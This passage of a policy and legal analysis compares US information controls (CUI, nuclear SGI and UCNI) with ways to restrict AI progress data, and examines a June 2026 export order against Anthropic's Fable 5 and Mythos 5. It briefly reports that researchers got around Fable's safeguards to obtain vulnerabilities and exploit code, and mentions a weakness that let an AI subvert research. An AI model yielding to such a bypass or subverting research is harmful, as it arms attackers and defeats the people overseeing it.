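The program was supposed to end confusion over labels, but contractors still complain about it. *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved* (Kyzer, 2026) describes contractors as unsure what information they must protect and who is responsible for identifying it. An industry source told Starks that agencies do not always mark CUI clearly. When the Pentagon asked for comments on CMMC in summer 2026, its chief information officer's office concluded that "inconsistent" marking had caused "operational friction", according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). Contractors and defense officials wanted the Pentagon's program offices to mark documents section by section.

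These complaints are mostly about unclear marks, and they don't show how often officials mark too much. But the rules encourage caution. Under the proposed contract rule, a contractor that finds what looks like unmarked CUI would have to treat it as CUI until the agency decides. Someone who challenges a mark must also obey it until the challenge is resolved. Part 2002 treats it as a misuse of CUI to mark information that doesn't qualify, but it leaves any punishment largely to the agency whose official applied the mark.

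The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of CMMC mainly because of cost. It said compliance costs and a shortage of assessors were driving small and innovative companies away from defense work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion. The Pentagon received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said more than half supported the pause.

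Certification may not have been the main expense. *CMMC Pause*, by Hive Systems, a company that sells compliance services, relays findings from a Federal News Network investigation into the Pentagon's internal summaries of 997 responses. Some respondents complained about the price of outside assessments, but respondents also frequently mentioned software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about what they had to protect. Those costs come largely from protecting CUI, which defense contracts had required for years, so pausing certification does not remove them.

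A leading AI company could easily afford to meet the standard. The cost matters more for outsiders that a government might ask to check the company's figures. Universities already find the requirements difficult. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, told the Pentagon that more flexible rules would help universities comply. A small nonprofit reviewing a lab's progress metrics as CUI would probably have to set up compliant systems before it could receive the data. That is easier than getting security clearances for its staff, but it could still keep some good reviewers out.

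Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. According to Hive Systems, they included better marking, a move to Revision 3 of the NIST standard and possibly a narrower restart of Phase 2, but the Pentagon had not approved any of them. Like the proposed contract rule, these steps concern how contractors protect CUI once they have it. They would not extend the program to a lab's own research records.

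## Nuclear controls on unclassified information

The CUI program can't cover a lab's own research records, but Congress has gone further for nuclear facilities by adding two sections to the Atomic Energy Act that let agencies control unclassified information and punish people who disclose it. Section 147, added in June 1980, created *Safeguards Information* (SGI) and binds private companies. Section 148, added in December 1981, created *Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (UCNI) and covers only government information. These sections are probably the closest American precedent for a law that would control AI progress information without classifying it.

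The agencies needed new statutes to restrict unclassified information. Since 1954, the Atomic Energy Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, has allowed the nuclear regulator to restrict information only where a law gives it that power.

### Safeguards Information

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, runs the SGI system. Section 147 covers information that specifically identifies a licensee's or applicant's detailed arrangements for:

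- guarding and keeping account of plutonium, enriched uranium and similar material;
- guarding other radioactive material;
- guarding equipment that is vital to a plant's safety, including where that equipment is.

Disclosing the information must also be reasonably likely to significantly harm public health and safety or national defense and security, by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely.

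The detailed rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information*, cover site security plans, alarm layouts, patrol routes, lock combinations, and the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. They also cover the parts of inspection reports that disclose weaknesses a plant has not yet fixed. After the plant fixes a weakness, officials may consider releasing the details, but they must weigh the effect on other plants with similar systems.

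Section 147 sets civil penalties for any person who breaks the rules, "whether or not a licensee". The Code of Federal Regulations also lets the NRC impose protection requirements on anyone who "produces, receives, or acquires" SGI. That includes a security consultant and, on its face, a reporter who receives a leaked guard plan, although enforcing the requirements against the reporter would raise a First Amendment problem.

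To see SGI, a person needs a *need to know*, an FBI criminal history check, and a finding, usually from a background check, that they are trustworthy and reliable. Some jobs exempt people from the checks. Participants in an NRC hearing, who may include opponents of a plant, can also request access. Whoever produced the information decides whether a participant needs it, unless NRC staff also hold it, in which case the staff decide. The hearing's presiding officer, who is independent of the plant, settles any dispute.

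The handling rules for Safeguards Information (SGI) are strict for unclassified information. Holders must mark every page, lock documents in a security container, and send them in two sealed envelopes. They may process SGI only on computers not connected to a network that unauthorized users can access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, that it had historically expected people to treat SGI more like classified information. It called the current rules on electronic processing "very restrictive" and a significant burden, particularly for companies designing new reactors.

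Under the proposal, people could view SGI on networked computers that met NIST SP 800-171, the standard for CUI. They could also discuss it over commercial encrypted lines without the NRC first approving the encryption. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists January 12, 2027, as the expected date of the final rule.

SGI generally has no expiry date. The control ends when the information no longer meets the criteria. That decision must be made by the NRC, with its approval, or in consultation with whoever made the original one. Control of shipment schedules, however, ends ten days after the last shipment in a series.

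### Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for producing nuclear weapons, asked Congress for a similar power soon after section 147 passed, according to Physics Today's *DOE proposal to restrict nuclear information strongly opposed*, an October 1983 article. Section 148, which the U.S. Code prints as *Dissemination of unclassified information*, covers three subjects:

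- the design of facilities that produce or use nuclear material;
- security measures for those facilities and for nuclear material;
- the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, where the government has declassified the information.

The harm test is like the one for SGI but also covers the illegal production of nuclear weapons. In January 1983, Congress narrowed section 148 to atomic energy defense programs, which left out civilian nuclear power.

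The Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2022), the regulation that implements section 148, requires that UCNI also be government information, a term it defines almost exactly as the classification order does. A private company must protect UCNI it receives from the government, but the definition doesn't cover the same information if a company works it out by itself with its own money.

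Anyone with a document they think may contain UCNI must send it to a *Reviewing Official* before finalizing it, filing it or sending it outside their organization. Reviewing Officials must complete training, pass a test and be retested after three years. They apply written guidance on what counts as UCNI and can't extend it on their own authority. If the guidance doesn't cover something that looks sensitive, they refer it to a more senior official.

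The Reviewing Official first checks whether the document is already widely available, for example in a public library or through an ordinary internet search. If so, the department can't control that document, but it can still control the same information in a document that is harder to find. Under a similar rule for AI, a growth rate in a lab's memo could stay controlled even after newspapers had printed it.

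UCNI is easier to share than SGI. The regulation requires no criminal history check and allows storage in a locked desk drawer. People with a need to know can get routine access if they belong to certain groups, such as federal employees, contractors, state officials, emergency responders and members of organizations with a formal agreement with the government. Many foreign nationals in these groups qualify, although the department may add conditions. Anyone else can apply in writing for access to specific information. The department has 30 days to grant or refuse the request, or to say when it will decide.

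Section 148 allows a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation, and the 2022 regulation puts the adjusted maximum at $278,786. The penalty applies to negligent as well as deliberate disclosures. Violations of either nuclear control can also be crimes under the same section of the Atomic Energy Act. Physics Today reported a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison for disclosing UCNI.

### The limits that Congress wrote in

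Both statutes require the agency to apply only the minimum restrictions needed to protect public health and safety or national defense and security. Neither authorizes withholding information from the responsible committees of Congress. Both let courts review whether the agency has applied the control correctly, under FOIA's procedure for challenging a refused request.

Section 147 also bars the NRC from prohibiting disclosure of the routes and quantities of shipments of nuclear waste and several other radioactive materials, even though a saboteur might find this information useful. Section 148 has no comparable provision, but the Department of Energy's regulation exempts basic scientific information, radiation exposure data and other personal health information, and information about transporting low-level radioactive waste. The regulation also forbids officials to use UCNI to hide violations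 of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

In return, the statutes let agencies refuse FOIA requests under Exemption 3, which a CUI mark cannot do. An agency that held an AI company's progress figures under a similar statute could withhold them without showing that they were confidential commercial information.

The reporting duties have not lasted as well as the other limits. Section 147 required the NRC to report to Congress every quarter on how it had applied its rules, but that duty ended in 2000. When it issues a new SGI rule or order, the NRC must still report to Congress, justify the restriction and set out alternatives. In 2013 Congress repealed section 148's requirement for quarterly public reports, but the 2022 edition of the department's regulation still requires a quarterly report on any new kinds of information that officials have decided to treat as UCNI.

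### The dispute over the first UCNI rule

The Department of Energy read its new power broadly when it proposed its first UCNI rule in April 1983. The proposal defined "nuclear material" as any material the Secretary of Energy determined to be nuclear material. It also said that nothing in the rule would stop the Secretary from designating information the rule didn't describe.

Physics Today reported that 18 Democratic members of Congress objected, arguing that Congress had wanted only minimum restrictions. The National Archives, which seldom joined such disputes, called it "bad policy" to protect a category that the department had not yet defined.

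Universities worried about their teaching and their libraries. Stanford thought the definition might cover much of its coursework in physics, electrical engineering and materials science, and perhaps political science courses on arms control. It also feared the rule might apply to some unknown part of its roughly five million library volumes. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, pointed out that the department would not review or mark material it had already released, so universities would have to find the controlled documents themselves and could face penalties if they missed one. Librarians counted more than 300,000 microfiche of the department's reports in 36 academic libraries.

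Others feared losing information about health and safety. South Carolina's health department had recently used data from the Savannah River nuclear plant to document serious environmental damage. Nevada worried that the rule could deny access to radiation records for workers at its nuclear test site, and to information about high-level waste passing through the state. The main union for atomic workers said its members and their families might be unable to protect themselves from radiation.

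Thomas Davies, a retired rear admiral and former arms control official, argued that secrecy could make nuclear material less secure. *The New York Times* had used FOIA to make the department disclose how much nuclear material commercial processing plants couldn't account for. Davies said the embarrassing figure had led to better controls. He accepted that some information needed protection, but thought that in many cases disclosure improved security more than it increased the risk.

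The department said its critics had misunderstood the rule, which it considered necessary because terrorists were becoming more sophisticated. But it delayed the rule, held public hearings and published a revised version in August 1984. According to the Association of College & Research Libraries' *Washington Hotline*, the department made four changes that mattered to librarians:

1. It would not retrieve documents that were already widely available.
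2. Private individuals and libraries would not have to search for, review or control unmarked documents.
3. It would allow the release of the harmless parts of documents that contained UCNI.
4. People outside government who had a need to know could get special access.

Sandra Peterson, who testified for the American Library Association, still questioned the idea of restricting unclassified information. But she accepted that Congress had ordered the department to issue rules, and she praised the new version as realistic.

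An earlier version of the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* dates from April 1985, two years after the first proposal. The current regulation replaced it in 2008. It exempts radiation exposure data, which meets one of Nevada's objections, but its exemption for waste transport covers only low-level waste, and Nevada had asked about high-level waste.

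### An outline of an AI version

A statute on AI progress information could borrow section 147's reach into private companies, the UCNI rule's review process and the lessons of the 1983 dispute. In outline, it might run as follows:

1. **Covered facts.** Non-public information that specifically identifies a large AI developer's detailed division of computing power, its estimates of how much particular techniques have sped up its research, or its solutions to research bottlenecks.
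2. **Harm test.** Disclosure must be reasonably likely to harm national security significantly, by making it much easier for a foreign rival to reproduce a specific advance.
3. **Persons bound.** Developers that train models above a set amount of computing power, their staff and contractors, and outside evaluators who agree to the terms. The law would not bind people who worked out the facts for themselves or received them from a leak.
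4. **Review and access.** Trained officials would decide what qualified, using published criteria. Outside evaluators could apply for access and would get an answer within 30 days.
5. **Exclusions.** Overall growth rates, the split of computing power between safety and capabilities, basic research, information already public, disclosures to Congress, and facts that investors are entitled to know. Incidents would be excluded once the developer had fixed the weakness involved. Nobody could use the control to hide lawbreaking, embarrassment or a safety failure.
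6. **End date.** Six months, or the release of the model concerned if that came first. An agency could renew the control once, after explaining its reasons to Congress.

The harm test matters most. If officials could control a fact because it might encourage rivals to race, the law could cover almost any striking figure, including METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. If they instead had to identify an advance that a rival could reproduce, the law would mostly cover method details and the few metrics that reveal them.

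The end date is a deliberate departure from the nuclear model. A guard plan remains useful to an attacker as long as the guards follow it, but a training result can lose most of its value when competitors find something better. Six months is only a guess at how long that takes. With a fixed date, officials would at least have to justify continued secrecy, which neither nuclear statute requires.

A law this narrow might not change much, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to hide the details it would cover. It would make leaks by staff and contractors punishable and protect the government's copies from FOIA requests. But Congress could provide the FOIA protection with a much shorter law that left companies free to publish. The full statute would make the most difference when a company wanted to publish a detail and the government wanted to stop it, which is also when the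 constitutional objections would be strongest.

### Guard plans and growth rates

Hiding a nuclear plant's patrol routes does little harm to public debate, because people can argue about nuclear power without knowing them. But governments and the public need to know how fast AI research is moving to decide whether to slow it down, require more testing or prepare for job losses. This speed is more like the amount of missing nuclear material that *The New York Times* uncovered. Section 147 protects a plant's detailed procedures for accounting for nuclear material but does not mention such totals, and it expressly keeps the quantities in many shipments public.

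Some AI information does resemble a guard plan, such as how a lab protects its model weights, the layout of its data centers, a full list of what AI systems may do without human approval, and an unfixed weakness that let an AI subvert research. An attacker could use these details directly, and a summary would usually be enough for the public. The SGI approach to inspection reports would suit them well. Officials would protect information about a weakness until the lab had fixed it and then reconsider, which should also make it harder for a lab to hide a safety failure indefinitely.

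AI labs also hold no federal license to develop their models. Section 147 allows penalties against people who aren't licensees, but it protects only information about licensees and license applicants. Through licensing, the NRC learns who has sensitive information and gets inspectors and a way to enforce its rules. An AI law would need a substitute, such as a duty to register above a certain amount of computing power. Even then, defining the covered information would be harder. A nuclear plant's operator knows where the fences and alarms are, but a lab might have to decide whether a chart in a researcher's notes revealed enough about a technique to qualify. Stanford's objection would also be stronger, because academics openly study how to train models and how fast they improve.

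The UCNI model would avoid much of this trouble by covering only government information. Like the CUI program, however, it would not cover a lab's own figures. It could protect the government's analysis and test results after an agency had shared them with a lab, and it would allow fines for disclosure, which the CUI rules themselves do not.

The two nuclear controls are also designed to stop weaker opponents than the ones that worry people like Arnold. The NRC justified its proposed loosening partly by saying that its security rules focus on non-state actors, such as terrorists. A locked cabinet and a background check may be enough to stop them. But a foreign intelligence service could recruit an employee or break into a lab's network, and a law that only forbade disclosure would not stop it. Such a law would mainly restrain people who obey the law, including the researchers and journalists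 who might expose a problem. Existing nuclear controls have sometimes kept safety facts from the public, under the looser label "official use only".

Controlling information also does not ensure that the government receives it. The NRC sees a plant's security plan because it regulates the plant, not because the plan is SGI. An AI lab has no comparable regulator, so it could mark data on its research speed as controlled and tell no official about it. A secrecy law for AI would therefore need a separate requirement that labs report such data to the government.

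## Deemed exports and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Congress would have to pass a nuclear-style secrecy law for AI, but export law already binds private companies. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used it to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners its two most powerful public models. The order came in a private letter, took effect at once and had no end date. It was about hacking rather than the speed of AI research, but it shows how quickly an official can act against one company without classifying anything.

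The rules involved are the *Export Administration Regulations* (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most of the rules concern things that leave the country, but the *deemed-export* rule covers what people show or tell foreigners inside the United States.

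### How a conversation becomes an export

If an engineer in California explains a controlled chip design to a colleague on a work visa, the law treats her as having sent it to the colleague's home country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* contains most of the steps that lead to this result:

1. **The item must be subject to the EAR.** Almost anything in the United States or of American origin qualifies. The main exceptions for information are published material, the results of fundamental research, university course teaching, and anything outside the regulations' definition of "technology".
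2. **Someone must release it.** Under section 734.15, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either of these in speech or writing. Knowingly handing over a password that leads to an unauthorized release also requires permission. Giving someone in the United States object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, is not a deemed export.
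3. **The recipient must be a foreign person.** US citizens and permanent residents (green card holders) are exempt, as are protected people such as refugees. Students, tourists and employees on work visas are not.
4. **The release counts as an export to that person's country.** This means the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain counts as British, even while visiting the United States.
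5. **The company needs a license if it would need one to send the item to that country.** Many releases therefore need no license, because the item isn't sensitive or the country is friendly.
6. **Breaking the rule can bring heavy penalties.** The Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for willful violations. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction.

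Each license application covers only one person. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), the employer must send the person's passport, visa and work authorization, along with a résumé that explains any gaps in employment or education. The employer must also describe how it will keep the technology from colleagues who lack permission. The bureau's policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts its conditions. One standard condition is a yearly report on the person's job and immigration status.

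### The brief control on model weights

Before 2025, export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips. A week before President Biden left office, BIS added model weights to the control list in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The new category, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. Companies would need a license to export them to any country, including allies, because BIS thought storing weights abroad increased the risk of theft.

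BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025, to comply with the rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the whole rule and stopped enforcing it. The repeal was still incomplete on August 17, 2026, when the regulations still contained a provision on foreign-made model weights in category 4E091.

Even if the category had been in force in June 2026, it would have been of little use against Anthropic's customers, because it covered model weights, which customers never receive when they use a model over the internet.

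### The letter of June 12

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

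The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique could help produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and said other public models could find them without any bypass.

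Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on Friday evening. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes its main demand, which was that Anthropic apply for a license before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

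Lawyers call this kind of notice an *is-informed letter*. BIS uses it to tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular export, without publishing the requirement or asking for comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific buyers. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreigner in the world.

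Lutnick cited two legal authorities, and each has a limit that makes it an awkward basis for the order:

- **Section 744.22 of the EAR** lets BIS send an immediate letter if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's order applied just as much to Canada.
- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. But four House members, two from each party, said that Congress had attached an interagency and public notice process to this power.

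In a June 18 letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), the four asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not require one. That may be right about section 744.22, but it does not answer the question about section 4817.

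The order expressly covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company also had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality as they used the models, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

### How the controls ended

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also exempted those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

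By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company had also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for official research.

None of this had much to do with nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreigners out, and the company did not claim to have found a way to identify them. Lutnick dropped his rule about who could use the models after their behavior changed. The rule seems to have worked mainly as leverage. Even the partial lifting on June 26 relied on a list of trusted organizations, whose staff could use Mythos regardless of nationality.

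The order also did not cover models that companies use internally before release, which probably matter most for speeding up AI research. In *Under the Radar*, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, notes that Lutnick named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Foreign employees who lost access to Mythos could still have used a more capable successor. AFPI says some reports suggest that such a model finished training in late June.

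### Is using a hosted model a "release"?

When a customer in Toronto sends Fable a question, Anthropic's servers send back an answer, but the model stays on the servers. The order's legality depends largely on whether Anthropic has exported anything besides the answer.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the government's legal framework was plausible but that its strength depends on what the government was trying to control. Model weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would apply to foreign employees who can access them, but not to ordinary customers.

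Rozenshtein also sees an argument for controlling some of the model's answers. The EAR define technology partly as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But most answers are harmless, so a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. He is most doubtful that remote use is an export at all, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

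*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, replies that Lutnick could not rely on the theory about answers, because his letter named the models and did not mention individual answers or the controlled items they might help to build. An answer the model has not yet written is also only a potential release. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

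The essay anticipates that the Commerce Department would point to *distillation*, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. The essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from its object code, which is difficult but possible. The EAR still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, so the possibility of distillation should not make ordinary use of a model a release. The comparison is good but imperfect, because a rival may get enough from distillation without recovering the original weights. Even so, the risk comes from bulk querying, and a ban on every question from a foreigner is much broader than necessary.

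The government's own record also counts against it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in late June. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

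The critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary customers. Section 734.15 requires that a foreign person's inspection reveal technology or source code, and a chat window normally shows neither. But even the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving foreign employees access to the weights is probably a release. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for Anthropic's own foreign researchers, including some whom the company might have needed to fix the safeguards.

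The essay also suggests Anthropic could argue that the EAR do not cover widely disseminated software. That defense looks weaker, because the public could use Fable but never had a copy of it.

If the critics are right, Anthropic might have legally kept serving foreign customers. But it had just filed confidentially for an initial public offering, and testing that theory would have risked criminal charges. An is-informed letter can be effective even if its legal basis is weak, because the recipient has strong reasons to comply before contesting it.

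Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control under 0Y521, a holding category in the EAR, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Companies would then know in advance which models officials were worried about.

### The Legion suit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software, was the first company to challenge the order in court. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It sued the government in Washington on June 23, asking a judge to vacate the order, and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

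Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and every other law that might support it. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) considers Legion's most important argument to be the major questions doctrine, under which the executive branch needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had relied on this doctrine in February when it struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs. Legion also argued that the models count as "informational materials", which another sanctions law protects partly for free-speech reasons.

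Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which removed most of what the company wanted a judge to stop. No court appears to have ruled since then on whether remote access is a release. The government could ask the court to dismiss the case as moot. Legion's best response would probably be that officials could issue such an order again, since a defendant usually cannot end a case just by temporarily stopping the conduct.

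Statements by two officials give some support to Legion's response. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process in Executive Order 14409. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and a member of the president's task force on superintelligence, vowed to use export controls and other powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

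Michael's threat may also make a future order harder to defend. Section 744.22 covers the risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service, and a company's failure to cooperate is weak evidence of that risk. Michael has also called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" on social media, and the Pentagon has named Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. If BIS sent Anthropic another letter, the company could argue that the stated reason was a pretext.

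Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes giving the government a narrower emergency power. Officials would have to justify each order in writing with independently validated findings, and an order would lapse if they missed its deadlines. Lutnick's letter would have met neither requirement.

### What sorting by nationality costs

AFPI says more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and uses the figure to argue for closer government scrutiny of their work. It adds that as many as 50% of all researchers there may be unvetted Chinese nationals. Both figures could be right only if hardly any of the foreign staff were Indian, Canadian or European, so the second is best read as an upper limit.

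Not all foreign researchers would need a license, also because some have green cards. If 500 of a lab's 1,000 researchers were foreign nationals and 200 of those had green cards, a worldwide control like Lutnick's would require the lab to file applications for the other 300. Any of them could be shut out of their own project while BIS decided. An ordinary control would affect fewer people, because it would apply only to those from countries for which a license was required.

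Tracking who may see what could be as disruptive as the paperwork. A controlled training method might come up in meetings, chat messages and shared code, and each disclosure could count as a release. A lab would have to split its teams by nationality or restrict the method to a small group. Rozenshtein warns that such controls would make it very difficult for American labs to attract the foreign talent they depend on. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that customers should also consider whether they needed to check the nationality of employees who used AI.

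Nationality is also a poor guide to who will leak. The rule exempts a Chinese citizen who has a green card but covers a colleague with the same background and job who is still waiting for one. It never covers American citizens, although a foreign intelligence service could recruit them too. The rule does let BIS review a person's education, jobs and military service before they see the technology, which might catch some spies. But a lab could vet everyone with access to its most sensitive methods, regardless of nationality.

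Lutnick's order shut out some people who were helping to make the models safer. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and its British staff would have needed a license to continue under the order. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that the cut-off gave allied countries another reason to build their own AI or turn to openly available models, many of them Chinese.

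Universities have more protection if they publish their research. The deemed-export rule does not cover fundamental research, which BIS describes as work whose results researchers ordinarily share and have not agreed to keep secret. But a professor who agreed to check a lab's controlled technology in confidence could lose that protection for the project. She might then need a license for each foreign student on her team, or have to leave those students out.

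## Whether export law can reach progress metrics

The June 2026 order restricted two models. To restrict a figure instead, such as the speed of a company's research, officials would have to fit it into rules written for things like chips, machine tools and aircraft parts. Two questions decide whether they could:

1. Is the fact "technology"? If it isn't, the EAR don't apply to it, apart from some rules on foreign boycotts.
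2. If it is technology, does the company need a license to send it to a particular country?

### Technology, development and "required"

Under BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, technology is "information necessary for" developing, producing or using an item, or for operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing it. The information can take any form, including speech, formulas, tables, and what someone learns by looking at a machine. An item can be a physical product, software or other technology.

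*Development* covers every stage before serial production, including design research, design data and the testing of prototypes. The definition is modeled on manufacturing, where a company designs a product and then makes many copies. An AI company does most of its work before it has anything to copy, so nearly everything its researchers do to create a model counts as development.

Whether a company needs a license depends mainly on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of sensitive items. The General Technology Note, in BIS's *General Technology and Software Notes*, extends the list's controls to technology *required* to develop, produce or use a listed item, according to the provisions in each category. Only the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the level that makes the item sensitive counts as "required".

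BIS gives the example of a product that is on the list if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Three production methods can get it to 399 MHz at most. A manufacturer that adds two more methods can reach 400 MHz. Only those two are "required", even though the manufacturer needs all five.

Technology not on the list falls into a residual category called EAR99. Companies can usually send it abroad without a license unless the destination is embargoed or the EAR restrict the user or the purpose.

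"Necessary" is thus a much looser word than "required". BIS revised several of these definitions in a 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, and issued a question-and-answer guide of the same name. Four commenters wanted BIS to add "required" to the definition of "technology". BIS refused because the EAR also cover technology that is not on the list.

### Seven facts about AI

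| Fact | Is it technology? | Does it need a license for most countries? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, in BIS's view | Only under a 2025 rule that BIS does not enforce |
| Training code | BIS treats source code much like technology | Probably not |
| Reinforcement-learning recipe | Yes | Probably not |
| Scaling-law coefficient | Arguable | Probably not |
| Split of computing power between tasks | Arguable if detailed | Probably not |
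| Finding that progress is 1.9 times faster | No | No |
| Count of safety incidents | No | No |

BIS classified model weights as technology when it put them in category 4E091, since the letter E marks the list's technology group. Weights also resemble software, which the EAR cover too. BIS has stopped enforcing the category, and the law firm Pillsbury says this leaves companies to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

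**Training code** is software, but the deemed-export rule treats source code the same way as technology. The 2025 control covered weights but not the code that produces them, so the code is probably EAR99.

A **reinforcement-learning recipe** is the clearest case of technology among the seven, because another company could use it to build something. It is probably EAR99 too, but BIS could change that by adding models or training methods to the list. Suppose the list covered any model that scored above 80 on some test, along with the technology required to develop it. If standard methods reached 79 and a new way of rewarding the model raised the score to 85, only the new method would be "required". The company would need a license to send that method to a country covered by the control, even if the recipient planned to use it on a small, unlisted model.

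A threshold based on computing power, like the one in the 2025 rule, would work less well. A recipe that gets better results from the same amount of computing does not help a model pass 10^26 operations, so a company could argue that the recipe was not "required", even though it might be the secret a rival most wanted.

A **scaling-law coefficient** is harder to classify. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. In a simple version, model error equals *a* × *C*^(−*b*), where *C* is training compute. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts error by about 11%. Companies use such formulas to decide how large to make the next model and how much data to train it on, so the coefficient looks like design data.

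A single coefficient is probably not technology, because an engineer can do little with it unless she also knows the data and model design behind it. A company could also argue that the coefficient is not "necessary" because a rival could measure its own, but this argument is weaker, since a rival could also rediscover a training recipe, which is clearly technology. A table of coefficients for an unreleased design, together with the settings that produced them, probably is technology.

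Whether export law can reach the **split of computing power** depends on the level of detail. The split between safety and capabilities, or between products and research, is a management decision, and no one could learn from it how to build a model. But the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning for a particular model is one of the settings in that model's training recipe. A company-wide breakdown by stage of training falls between the two.

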